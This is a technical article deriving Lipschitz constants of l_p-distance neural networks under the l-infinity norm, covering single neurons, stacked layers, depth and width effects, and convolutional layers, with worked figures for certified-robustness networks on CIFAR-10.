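# Lipschitz constants of l_p-distance neural networks under the l-infinity norm

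## L_p-distance networks and the Lipschitz constant

An l_p-distance network is a neural network whose units measure distance. Each unit holds a vector of learned numbers and outputs the distance between that vector and the unit's input, plus a constant. A unit in an ordinary network instead multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Researchers have used distance networks mainly to classify images, some to reduce the computation needed and others to prove that small changes to an image cannot change the predicted class.

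That second aim is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the class that the image classifier GoogLeNet predicted for a photograph by shifting each input value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. A network's Lipschitz constant limits this kind of behaviour because it is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. For a distance network, the constant depends heavily on which distance the units compute.

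### Norms and small perturbations

A norm assigns a size to a vector. For a vector v with d coordinates and a number p of at least 1, the l_p norm is

‖v‖_p = (|v_1|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p).

The vector v = (3, −4) has l_1 norm 3 + 4 = 7, l_2 (Euclidean) norm 5, and l_8 norm about 4.05. As p grows, the coordinate largest in absolute value increasingly dominates the sum. The limit is the l-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute coordinate, here 4. The l_p distance between two vectors is the l_p norm of their difference.

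The choice of norm matters much more for images than for inputs with two coordinates, because an image has thousands. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 3,072 coordinates. An l-infinity perturbation of size epsilon changes each coordinate by at most epsilon. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is epsilon = 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. All 3,072 values may move at once. If they all move by the full amount, the perturbation has an l_2 norm of 1.74 and an l_1 norm of about 96, while its l-infinity norm is still 0.031. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses a limit of 8/255 for its l-infinity ranking on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for its l_2 ranking, so the l-infinity limit allows perturbations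 with an l_2 norm more than three times as large as the l_2 limit does. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still tests at 8/255, alongside the smaller 2/255.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified limiting the largest coordinate of a change to the input, rather than, say, its Euclidean length, by pointing to how computers store images. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two inputs differently if they differ by less than that in every coordinate. This condition is a bound on the l-infinity norm of the difference. But the argument covers only changes below 1/255, and the CIFAR-10 limit is 8/255.

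The justification for the larger limit is perceptual, and weaker. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture which images look alike. They used l-infinity perturbations as a natural choice and called better notions of similarity an important direction for research. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) states that l_p distances are not an adequate measure of perceptual similarity, and that minimal geometric transformations of an image can also fool a classifier. The l-infinity limit is therefore a convention, useful because it is simple and makes results comparable.

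### The distance neuron and the networks built from it

An ordinary neuron with input x, weights w and bias b outputs σ(w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum and σ is a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. An l_p-distance neuron outputs

u(x) = ‖x − w‖_p + b.

Suppose x = (0.2, 0.9), w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0. The ordinary neuron computes the weighted sum 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The distance neuron takes the l_p norm of x − w = (−0.3, 0.4) and outputs 0.7 for p = 1, 0.5 for p = 2 and 0.4 for p = ∞. A large weighted sum in the ordinary neuron indicates that the input resembles the weights, as does a small output in the distance neuron.

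A distance neuron needs no activation function because the distance is already nonlinear, whereas a stack of weighted sums without activation functions would collapse into one weighted sum. Doubling the weights of an ordinary neuron doubles how much its weighted sum changes when the input changes. In a distance neuron, w only sets the point from which the neuron measures distance, and b only shifts the result. Its worst-case sensitivity therefore depends only on p and the number of inputs, and training cannot raise it by making the parameters large.

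A layer is a set of such neurons that all receive the same input, each with its own w and b. A network is a chain of layers, in which the outputs of one layer form the input vector of the next:

x_k^(l) = ‖x^(l−1) − w^(l,k)‖_p + b^(l,k)

for neuron k of layer l, with x^(0) the image. The last layer has one neuron per class. Since a small distance marks a good match, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, reverse the sign of the last layer's outputs and use them as class scores, and the highest score gives the prediction. The reversal has no effect on how far the scores can move. The name l_p-distance network is reserved here for finite p. With p infinite the same construction is an l-infinity-distance network.

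Most of the numbers in this subject refer to the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained. It takes 3,072 colour values as input and has six fully connected layers: five hidden layers of 5,120 neurons each and an output layer of 10. Each neuron in the first layer therefore has 3,072 inputs, and each neuron in a later layer has 5,120. The network has about 121 million learned coordinates, most of them in the four connections between hidden layers.

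### What a Lipschitz constant measures

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The norm on the left measures the change in the output and the norm on the right the change in the input. They need not be the same norm, and K has no meaning until someone has stated both. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded constants, accordingly define the condition for a pair of spaces, each with its own distance.

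A linear function shows how much the choice of norm matters. Let f(x) = 3x_1 − 4x_2. The output is a single number, so every l_p norm measures its change the same way, and only the input norm makes a difference. If each coordinate may change by up to epsilon, the output rises most when x_1 rises by epsilon and x_2 falls by epsilon, for a total of 7 epsilon. If the Euclidean length of the change is at most epsilon, the output rises most when the change points in the direction (3, −4), and it rises by 5 epsilon. If the absolute changes sum to at most epsilon, the largest possible change in the output is 4 epsilon, which comes from changing only x_2. The last column below gives the corresponding worst-case changes for the sum of all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

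| Norm on the input | Size of (3, −4) | Constant of 3x_1 − 4x_2 | Constant of the sum of 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| l_2 | 5 | 5 | 55.4 |
| l-infinity | 4 | 7 | 3,072 |

Under the l-infinity norm, the Lipschitz constant of a weighted sum is the l_1 norm of its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this fact to explain adversarial examples. With n inputs and weights of average size m, a perturbation of size epsilon can change the sum by epsilon times m times n. The effect grows in proportion to n, even though the perturbation looks no larger in a bigger image.

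An l-infinity-distance neuron computes the l-infinity distance between its input x and its weight vector w. By the triangle inequality, moving the input from x to x′ changes this distance by at most the l-infinity distance between x and x′. If no input coordinate moves by more than epsilon, the output therefore changes by at most epsilon, regardless of the number of inputs. This holds for every neuron in the layer, so each input to the next layer also changes by at most epsilon. Repeating the argument for each layer shows that the whole network is 1-Lipschitz under the l-infinity norm, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

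This argument needs infinite p. A single l_p-distance neuron has Lipschitz constant 1 when its input is measured in the l_p norm, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues remark that this fails for a layer, so measuring everything in the l_p norm does not extend the argument to finite p. For example, with p = 2 and 5,120 neurons that share the same w, an input change of Euclidean length epsilon can move every output by epsilon, which moves the output vector by about 72 epsilon in the l_2 norm.

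### Margin, certified radius and certified accuracy

A known Lipschitz constant makes it possible to compute a robustness guarantee from a classifier's scores. The margin of an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. A certified radius is a perturbation size below which the prediction provably cannot change. If a network is 1-Lipschitz under the l-infinity norm, half the margin is a certified radius, because a perturbation can change each score by at most the perturbation's size. Computing this radius takes one ordinary run of the network. By contrast, the programs that verify ordinary networks have a worst-case running time exponential in the size of the network (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*).

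A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image that changes the prediction, and the true distance may be much larger. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties, since a network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, and a linear classifier is easy to certify even if its radii are tiny. They add that a radius establishes only that a prediction is stable, so a network can also have a large radius at an image it confidently misclassifies.

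Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius exceeds a stated epsilon. It is usually reported with accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that uses repeated gradient steps to search for the worst perturbation within a given size. PGD can miss a damaging perturbation, so accuracy under it is an upper estimate of the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of that size. The reference network of Zhang, Cai and colleagues classified 56.80% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At epsilon = 8/255, its accuracy was 37.46% under a 20-step PGD attack, and its certified accuracy was 33.30%. Its true robust accuracy at that epsilon must therefore lie between 33.30% and 37.46%.

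### Where distance networks come from

Distance neurons were first used on a large scale in deep learning to save computation. *AdderNet* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the weighted sums in image networks with negative l_1 distances, which need only additions and subtractions. In a layer with 512 input channels and 3-by-3 filters, this removes 4,608 multiplications per output value. The AdderNet version of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reached 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with no multiplications in its convolutional layers. *Secure and Efficient $L^p$-Norm Computation for Two-Party Learning Applications* (2025) still describes AdderNet as a nearly multiplication-free network.

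In a small digit-recognition network built from distance layers, Chen and colleagues measured a first-layer gradient of 0.0009 at the start of training, compared with 0.2261 for the ordinary version. They rescaled the learning rate layer by layer to compensate. They also put batch normalization, which shifts and rescales the outputs to a standard range, after each distance layer. Batch normalization is harmless when the goal is to save computation, but not when the goal is robustness, because rescaling the outputs also rescales any perturbation in them.

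Zhang, Cai and colleagues introduced the l-infinity-distance network in 2021 to improve robustness. Earlier networks with controlled Lipschitz constants had given poor certified results under the l-infinity norm. Their network keeps only the shift step of batch normalization so that its Lipschitz constant stays at 1. They also proved that, on a bounded domain, such networks can approximate any scalar function that is 1-Lipschitz under the l-infinity norm, using layers only two neurons wider than the input. They stated that AdderNet offers no comparable guarantee, with or without batch normalization.

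The l-infinity distance gives gradients too sparse to learn from, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained with l_p-distance neurons, starting at p = 8, raising p step by step, and switching to infinite p for the last rounds. The finished network is 1-Lipschitz, but for most of its training it was not. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), working with the same CIFAR-10 architecture in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, identified this as a problem because a layer of l_p-distance neurons with d inputs can amplify an l-infinity change by a factor of up to d^(1/p), and the effect compounds across layers. How much can finite p raise the Lipschitz constant, and does it rise that much in a trained network?

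## The constant of a single neuron

For finite p, an l_p-distance neuron with d inputs has a Lipschitz constant of exactly d^(1/p) under the l-infinity norm, whatever its weights. This is the worst case over all inputs, but at a particular input x, the factor by which the neuron can amplify a small change lies between 1 and d^(1/p), depending on how x − w is spread over its coordinates. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues state the factor d^(1/p) as a proposition about a layer, and two short inequalities are enough to prove it.

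### Deriving the factor

Take two inputs x and x′. The bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, which leaves

|u(x′) − u(x)| = | ‖x′ − w‖_p − ‖x − w‖_p | ≤ ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ d^(1/p) ‖x′ − x‖_∞.

The first "≤" follows from the reverse triangle inequality. The vector x′ − w is the sum of x − w and x′ − x, so the triangle inequality gives ‖x′ − w‖_p ≤ ‖x − w‖_p + ‖x′ − x‖_p. The output can therefore rise by at most ‖x′ − x‖_p. Swapping x and x′ gives the same limit on how far it can fall.

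The triangle inequality holds for every p of at least 1 because t^p is then a convex function of t for t ≥ 0. Let r and s be nonzero vectors with l_p norms A and B. For each coordinate, |r_i + s_i|/(A + B) is at most a weighted average of |r_i|/A and |s_i|/B, with weights A/(A + B) and B/(A + B). By convexity, the p-th power of this weighted average is at most the weighted average of the p-th powers. The p-th powers of |r_i|/A sum to 1 over all coordinates, and so do those of |s_i|/B. The p-th powers of |r_i + s_i|/(A + B) therefore sum to at most 1, so ‖r + s‖_p ≤ A + B. Below p = 1, t^p is no longer convex and the inequality fails. For example, at p = 1/2, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum has size 4.

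The second "≤" compares the l_p and l-infinity norms of x′ − x. Let M be the l-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. Each of the d terms |x′_i − x_i|^p is at most M^p, so their sum is at most d·M^p. Taking the p-th root shows that the l_p norm is at most d^(1/p)·M.

Both steps can hold with equality at once, so no smaller constant works. Suppose every coordinate of x − w equals a positive number a, and x′ is x with epsilon added to every coordinate. The distance grows from d^(1/p)·a to d^(1/p)·(a + epsilon), a change of exactly d^(1/p)·epsilon. The first step is an equality because x′ − x points in the same direction as x − w, and the second because every coordinate changes by the same amount. The same argument works with mixed signs, as long as the coordinates of x − w have equal absolute values and each input moves away from its weight by epsilon. It also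 works at x = w, where the distance rises from 0 to d^(1/p)·epsilon.

Such inputs exist for every w, so training cannot lower the constant. However, they are not always valid images, whose colour values run from 0 to 1. If all the weights of a first-layer neuron lie strictly inside that range, w is a possible image, and the neuron attains d^(1/p) there. If some weights lie far outside the range, there may be no image that comes close to the worst case.

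| Inputs d | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 8 | p = 100 | p = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.33 | 1.023 | 1.002 |
| 3,072 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2.73 | 1.084 | 1.008 |
| 5,120 | 5,120 | 71.6 | 2.91 | 1.089 | 1.009 |

The last two rows use the input counts from the CIFAR-10 network of Zhang, Cai and colleagues. Since d^(1/p) = e^(ln(d)/p), the factor depends only on the ratio of ln(d) to p, and doubling p replaces the factor with its square root. The number of inputs matters little once p is moderately large. At p = 8, going from 3,072 to 5,120 inputs increases the number of inputs by two thirds but the constant by less than 7%. Bringing the factor close to 1 takes a much larger p, though. With 5,120 inputs, it drops below 2 at about p = 12, below 1.1 at about p = 90 and below 1.01 only at about p = 860.

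AdderNet uses l_1 distances, so it is at the other end of the table, where p = 1. A neuron with a 3-by-3 filter over 512 channels has 4,608 inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 4,608 before batch normalization.

### The constant at a given input

The local Lipschitz constant describes the amplification near one input. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, defines it as the largest ratio of output change to input change in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of that input. For a distance neuron it has a simple formula. Write z = x − w and differentiate ‖z‖_p with respect to each input. For p above 1 and z other than zero, the chain rule gives

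∂u/∂x_i = sign(z_i) · |z_i|^(p−1) / (Σ_j |z_j|^p)^((p−1)/p).

To first order, a small change in the input changes the output by a weighted sum of the coordinate changes, with these derivatives as the weights. As with any weighted sum under the l-infinity norm, the constant is the l_1 norm of the weights, here the gradient:

K(z) = Σ_i |z_i|^(p−1) / (Σ_i |z_i|^p)^((p−1)/p).

This agrees with a general theorem that Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) start from in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*. For a differentiable function on an open convex set, the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the gradient's dual norm, and the dual of the l-infinity norm is the l_1 norm. A distance has no gradient at its corner, z = 0, but this does not affect the result, because the proof in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020)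 requires a derivative only at almost every point on the line between two inputs.

Hölder's inequality bounds K(z) from above. As stated in *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025), it bounds the sum of products r_i·s_i by ‖r‖_p·‖s‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Setting every r_i to 1 and s_i to |z_i|^(p−1) gives K(z) ≤ d^(1/p). For nonzero z, K(z) reaches this bound only when all coordinates of z have the same absolute value.

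The smallest possible value of K(z) is 1. Rescaling z does not change K(z), so we can assume ‖z‖_p = 1. Then no coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value, so each |z_i|^(p−1) is at least |z_i|^p, and the |z_i|^p sum to 1. K(z) equals 1 only when z has a single nonzero coordinate, but it is close to 1 whenever one coordinate is much larger than the rest combined.

For a neuron with input x = (0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5) and weights w = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4), the difference z = x − w is (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1), and its l_2 norm is 0.5. At p = 2 the gradient is z divided by this norm, (0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so the local constant is 1.8. The table compares this z with two others that have the same l_2 norm.

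| z | Distance at p = 2 | K(z) at p = 2 | K(z) at p = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.009 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.189 |

A neuron's output therefore gives no information about its sensitivity. Raising p from 2 to 8 also leaves the middle row's constant much closer to 1 than to the maximum. The largest coordinate in that row is only twice the next largest, but the gradient formula raises this ratio to the power p − 1, giving 2 at p = 2 and 128 at p = 8.

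The local constant is exact only for infinitesimal changes. If each coordinate of the middle vector moves away from zero by 0.01, the l_2 distance grows by 0.01807, slightly more than 1.8 times the shift. If each moves by 1, the distance grows by 1.96. Equal shifts away from zero make the coordinates relatively closer in magnitude, which moves the amplification towards 2. A proof of robustness over a whole range of perturbations therefore needs more than the local constant at the original input.

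### Many inputs of random size

With thousands of inputs, neither extreme in the four-input table is typical. As a simple model, suppose the coordinates of z are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its spread can be set to 1, since rescaling z leaves K(z) unchanged. For large d, each sum in the formula is close to d times the average of one term. At p = 8 these averages follow from the formulas in Winkelbauer's *Moments and Absolute Moments of the Normal Distribution* (2012): 38.3 for |z_i|^7 and 105 for |z_i|^8. Hence

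K(z) ≈ 38.3 d / (105 d)^(7/8) ≈ 0.65 d^(1/8).

For 5,120 inputs, this is about 1.9, compared with a maximum of 2.91, and it varies by a few percent between draws. The same calculation at p = 2 gives 0.80 d^(1/2), or about 57, compared with a maximum of 71.6.

Random coordinates come near the maximum, even though reaching it requires all of them to be equal in size, because the local constant grows slowly with the number of coordinates that contribute. If k coordinates have the same size and the others are zero, the local constant is k^(1/p), so K(z)^p is an effective count of the contributing coordinates. For the normal model at p = 8, this count is about 168 out of 5,120, or 3%, but its eighth root is 65% of the maximum. A distribution without long tails comes closer. For example, coordinates spread evenly between −1 and 1 give about 0.85 d^(1/8), which is 2.5 for 5,120 inputs.

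A single large weight can undo this. Zhang, Cai and colleagues draw the initial weights of their network from a standard normal distribution. In layers with as many outputs as inputs, they then set the j-th weight of neuron j to −10. This makes the j-th coordinate of z much larger than the others, so neuron j outputs roughly its j-th input plus a constant. They chose this initialization because deeper versions of the network had been harder to train.

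It also lowers the local constant. At an all-zero input to one of these layers, z has one coordinate of 10 and 5,119 normally distributed ones. The large coordinate contributes 100 million to the sum of eighth powers, and all the others together contribute about half a million, so the local constant at p = 8 is about 1.015. At p = 2 it is about 57, almost what it would be without the large weight, because the squares of the 5,119 small coordinates add up to far more than the large coordinate's 100. Whether one coordinate dominates depends on p as well as on the weights. These figures apply only at the start of training, before the weights change.

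### The limit of infinite p

As p grows, d^(1/p) tends to 1 for any fixed d. Since K(z) lies between 1 and d^(1/p), the local constant tends to 1 at every input, including inputs where all coordinates of z are equal. The global constant of the l-infinity-distance neuron is therefore 1, as also follows directly from the triangle inequality.

The neuron's output converges as well. The largest coordinate of z is one of the terms in the sum that defines ‖z‖_p, so

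‖z‖_∞ ≤ ‖z‖_p ≤ d^(1/p) ‖z‖_∞.

The factor d^(1/p) also limits how far the l_p distance can exceed the l-infinity distance. Zhang, Cai and colleagues raise p to 1,000 before switching to infinite p. For a neuron with 5,120 inputs, the switch reduces the distance computed for a given input by less than 0.9%. At p = 8, with the same number of inputs, the l_p distance could be almost three times the l-infinity distance.

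If one coordinate of z is strictly the largest in absolute value, the derivative with respect to it tends to 1 or −1 as p tends to infinity, and the other derivatives tend to 0. *Uniquely realisable graphs in polyhedral normed spaces* (2025) proves a strong version of this convergence. It treats 1/p as a variable alongside the vector and shows that the norm is continuously differentiable in both, even at 1/p = 0, around points where all the norms concerned are differentiable. If k coordinates tie for the largest absolute value, each of their derivatives tends to 1/k in absolute value. The l-infinity distance has no gradient at such a point, but the sum of the absolute derivatives at finite p still tends to 1.

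Reducing the constant this way also has a drawback in the limit. Away from ties, small changes in only one input affect the l-infinity distance, so its gradient has a single nonzero entry. Finite p was attractive for training because it avoids this sparsity.

### From one neuron to a layer

A layer has the same Lipschitz constant as one of its neurons, because the l-infinity norm of the change in its output is the largest change in any single neuron's output. If no input changes by more than epsilon, each neuron's output changes by at most d^(1/p) times epsilon, so the layer's output does too, however many neurons it has. The layer attains this bound whenever one of its neurons does.

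The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives with one row for each output and one column for each input, gives the same result locally. Nair equates the local Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function with the norm of its Jacobian, which under the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute row sum. Each row is the gradient of one neuron, and its absolute sum is that neuron's K(z). A layer's local constant is therefore the largest K(z) among its neurons. This can be well above the K(z) of a typical neuron, but it never exceeds d^(1/p), however many outputs the layer has, because extra outputs add rows without lengthening any of them.

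Under the l-infinity norm, adding copies of a neuron does not change the constant. Extra outputs can raise it under the l_1 norm, where the relevant quantity is the largest absolute column sum, and under the l_2 norm.

The d in d^(1/p) is the number of inputs to each neuron. The final layer of the CIFAR-10 network has ten outputs, but each of its neurons takes 5,120 inputs and so has a constant of 2.91 at p = 8, the same as in a hidden layer with 5,120 outputs. The first layer also has 5,120 outputs, but the constant there is 2.73 because each neuron takes 3,072 colour values.

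## The constant of a stack of layers

The Lipschitz constant of an l_p-distance network is at most the product of its layers' constants. At p = 8, each of the six layers in the CIFAR-10 network amplifies an l-infinity change by less than a factor of 3, but the product of their constants is 568.

### Multiplying the constants

Take two layers, f followed by g, with constants K_f and K_g under the l-infinity norm. For any two inputs x and x′,

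‖g(f(x′)) − g(f(x))‖_∞ ≤ K_g ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖_∞ ≤ K_g K_f ‖x′ − x‖_∞.

The first step applies the definition of K_g to the vectors f(x) and f(x′), and the second applies the definition of K_f to x and x′. The pair therefore has a constant of at most K_g K_f. We can then treat the pair as one function and add a third layer, which multiplies the bound by that layer's constant, and repeat this up to the last layer. The norm on f's output must be the same as the norm on g's input, because both steps use the distance between f(x) and f(x′).

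*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) bounds ordinary feed-forward networks in this way, computing the constant of each layer in isolation and then multiplying. In an ordinary network those constants depend on the weights, so the bound changes as training proceeds. A distance layer has the constant d^(1/p) whatever its weights, so the product bound follows from the architecture and p alone. If each neuron in layer l has d_l inputs, the bound for L layers is

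K ≤ d_1^(1/p) · d_2^(1/p) · … · d_L^(1/p) = (d_1 · d_2 · … · d_L)^(1/p).

When all layers have the same number of inputs d, this becomes d^(L/p), which is the form that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues state.

The other operations in the network, such as adding biases and reversing the sign of the final scores, each contribute a factor of 1. So does the shift step that Zhang, Cai and colleagues keep from batch normalization, since after training it subtracts a stored mean, like a bias. Full batch normalization would also divide each output by its standard deviation s, which would add a factor of 1/s to the bound wherever it is applied.

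The product is only an upper bound, since the input that one layer amplifies most need not produce the worst case for the next layer. Still, the measured amplification in trained networks can exceed 100 at p = 8, so the bound is not vacuous.

### The CIFAR-10 network at p = 8

The table shows how an l-infinity perturbation of size epsilon propagates through the network. The last column gives the upper bound on the change after each layer, in multiples of epsilon.

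| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Factor at p = 8 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 5,120 | 2.91 | 7.94 |
| 3 | 5,120 | 2.91 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 5,120 | 2.91 | 67.1 |
| 5 | 5,120 | 2.91 | 195 |
| 6 (ten class scores) | 5,120 | 2.91 | 568 |

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues give the same figure, 568, for this network, and describe it as a six-layer network with d = 5,120. With those numbers, d^(L/p) is 5,120^(6/8), or 605. The figure of 568 comes from using the first layer's actual input count of 3,072, which gives 3,072^(1/8) · 5,120^(5/8). The formula d^(L/p) overstates the bound by less than 7%, because only one of the six factors is wrong and the eighth root shrinks the error. The formula would be exact if d were the geometric mean of the six input counts, about 4,700.

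The number of neurons in a layer affects the bound only through the layer that takes their outputs as inputs. No layer takes the ten class scores as inputs, so the number of classes does not affect the bound.

The networks that Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained on other images have smaller bounds at p = 8, mostly because they have fewer distance layers. Their network for MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, has five distance layers and a bound of 165. For TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they put a small ordinary network on top of five distance layers, which have a bound of 225. The cropped TinyImageNet images have 9,408 colour values each, three times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but the bound is only 15% higher than for five such layers on CIFAR-10.

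### The effect of p

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln K ≤ (ln d_1 + … + ln d_L) / p.

For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the sum is 8.03 + 5 · 8.54 = 50.7, so the bound is e^(50.7/p). The table gives this bound for several values of p, along with the factor for a single layer with 5,120 inputs and the bound for a ten-layer network that also has 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer.

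| p | One layer, 5,120 inputs | Six layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | about 10^22 | about 7 · 10^36 |
| 2 | 71.6 | about 10^11 | about 3 · 10^18 |
| 8 | 2.91 | 568 | about 40,600 |
| 16 | 1.71 | 24 | 202 |
| 32 | 1.31 | 4.9 | 14 |
| 64 | 1.14 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 1000 | 1.009 | 1.05 | 1.09 |

Doubling p replaces the bound for the whole network with its square root, just as it does for a single neuron. Doubling therefore reduces the bound by a much larger factor when p is small. Raising p from 8 to 16 cuts the six-layer bound by a factor of 24, while raising p from 32 to 64 cuts it by a factor of 2.2.

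AdderNet is a real example of the p = 1 case in the table. Two consecutive layers with 4,608 inputs per neuron have a product bound of about 21 million before batch normalization, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

Solving the logarithmic formula for p gives the value at which the bound falls to a chosen target K:

p = (ln d_1 + … + ln d_L) / ln K.

For a bound of K = 2, the six-layer network needs p = 50.7/0.693, or about 73, while a single neuron with 5,120 inputs needs about 12. The ratio is roughly six for any bound, because the network has six layers of similar width. The network needs p of about 530 for a bound of 1.1 and about 5,100 for a bound of 1.01.

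When p is much larger than 50.7, the bound is close to 1 + 50.7/p. At p = 1,000, just before training switches to infinite p, it is still about 5% above the l-infinity-distance network's bound of 1.

### Width and depth

Width and depth affect the bound very differently because it is the p-th root of a product of input counts. Doubling every input count in a stack of L layers, including the number of values in the image, multiplies the bound by 2^(L/p). At p = 8, this factor is 1.68 for six layers, or 1.54 if only the five hidden layers double in width. Each additional layer with 5,120 inputs multiplies the bound by 2.91 at the same p.

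At p = 8, the bound is more sensitive to the number of layers than to their width. Cutting all five hidden layers to a tenth of their width, 512 neurons each, lowers the bound from 568 to 135. Removing two of those layers and leaving the rest at full width lowers it to 67. Adding one layer adds 26 million learned coordinates to the network's 121 million. Raising the bound by the same amount through width alone would take about 28,000 neurons in each of the five hidden layers, giving the network about 3.3 billion coordinates.

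At fixed p, the bound grows exponentially with depth but only as a power of the width. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) warn of exponential growth with depth in networks generally, and keep each layer's constant near 1 to limit it. In a distance network, the only way to do this without changing the architecture is to raise p, and p has to rise in proportion to the depth. For the ten-layer network, p has to rise from 8 to about 13.4 to bring the bound down to 568.

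Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with five to ten layers, all using the schedule that starts at p = 8. At p = 8, the product bound is 195 for the five-layer network and about 40,600 for the ten-layer one. With the initialization that sets one weight of each neuron to −10, accuracy on unaltered test images was 56.56% for five layers and 57.18% for ten. The deeper network evidently learned to classify despite its far larger initial bound, but these accuracies don't measure its robustness.

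That initialization also avoids the growth that skip connections would cause. A skip connection, the common remedy for deep networks that train badly, adds a layer's input to its output. Cisse and colleagues show that when a network adds two branches, their constants add as well. A skip connection around a distance layer with a constant of 2.91 could therefore raise the constant to up to 3.91. Four such connections, one around each layer that maps 5,120 values to 5,120, would raise the six-layer bound at p = 8 from 568 to about 1,850. The increase would remain at infinite p, where each sum allows a factor of 2 and the bound for the finished network would be 16 instead of 1.

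Cisse and colleagues take a weighted average of the branches instead of a sum, so the constant is at most 1 if each branch's constant is at most 1. Zhang, Cai and colleagues get a similar benefit without a sum by initializing layers so that inputs pass through almost unchanged.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same neurons to many small patches of an image, so d in the bound is the number of values in one patch, regardless of the image's size. A distance neuron with a 3-by-3 filter over 128 channels has 9 · 128 = 1,152 inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1,152^(1/p).

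The layer can be split into two steps, as Cisse and colleagues do for ordinary convolutions. The first step copies the input into a list of overlapping patches, and the second applies the neurons to each patch. Copying a number does not change the largest absolute value in the list, so the first step has constant 1 under the l-infinity norm. But every copy adds to the l_2 norm. With 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a value can appear in nine patches, so the copying step can triple the l_2 norm of a change. Zeros added around the edge of the image never change, so they do not affect the constant in either norm.

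Zhang, Cai and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Its five convolutional distance layers all use 3-by-3 filters.

| Convolutional layer | Input channels | Inputs per neuron | Factor at p = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 128 | 1,152 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 128 | 1,152 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 256 | 2,304 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 256 | 2,304 | 2.63 |

The product is about 61, compared with 195 for the first five layers of the fully connected network. Just over half of the reduction, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the first layer, where each neuron takes 27 colour values as input instead of 3,072. The constants of the later layers fall less because a patch with many channels is a long vector. The third layer moves its filters two pixels at a time, which halves the height and width of its output but doesn't change the patch size, so the constant stays the same.

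The complete network loses this advantage because the convolutions are followed by a fully connected distance layer with 65,536 inputs (16 by 16 positions with 256 channels each). This layer's factor at p = 8 is exactly 4, the largest in the network, and it raises the bound to 244. The comparable fully connected design has only five distance layers, so its bound stays at 195. In both designs, two ordinary layers follow the distance layers, and their constants depend on their weights.

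A design that didn't flatten the image into a vector would keep more of the gain. It would also make the bound independent of image size, since a larger image has more patches of the same size.

### Measuring in other norms

The growth may be an artefact of mixing norms. Each neuron computes an l_p distance, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 when its input is measured in the l_p norm. The factor d^(1/p) appears only when converting from the l-infinity norm, and the product bound converts at every layer. It might be better to convert once, at the input, and use the l_p norm from there on.

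The difficulty is that a layer has many outputs. Suppose its input changes by an amount with l_p norm delta. Each of its n neurons then changes by at most delta, so the l_p norm of the change in the output is at most

(n · delta^p)^(1/p) = n^(1/p) · delta.

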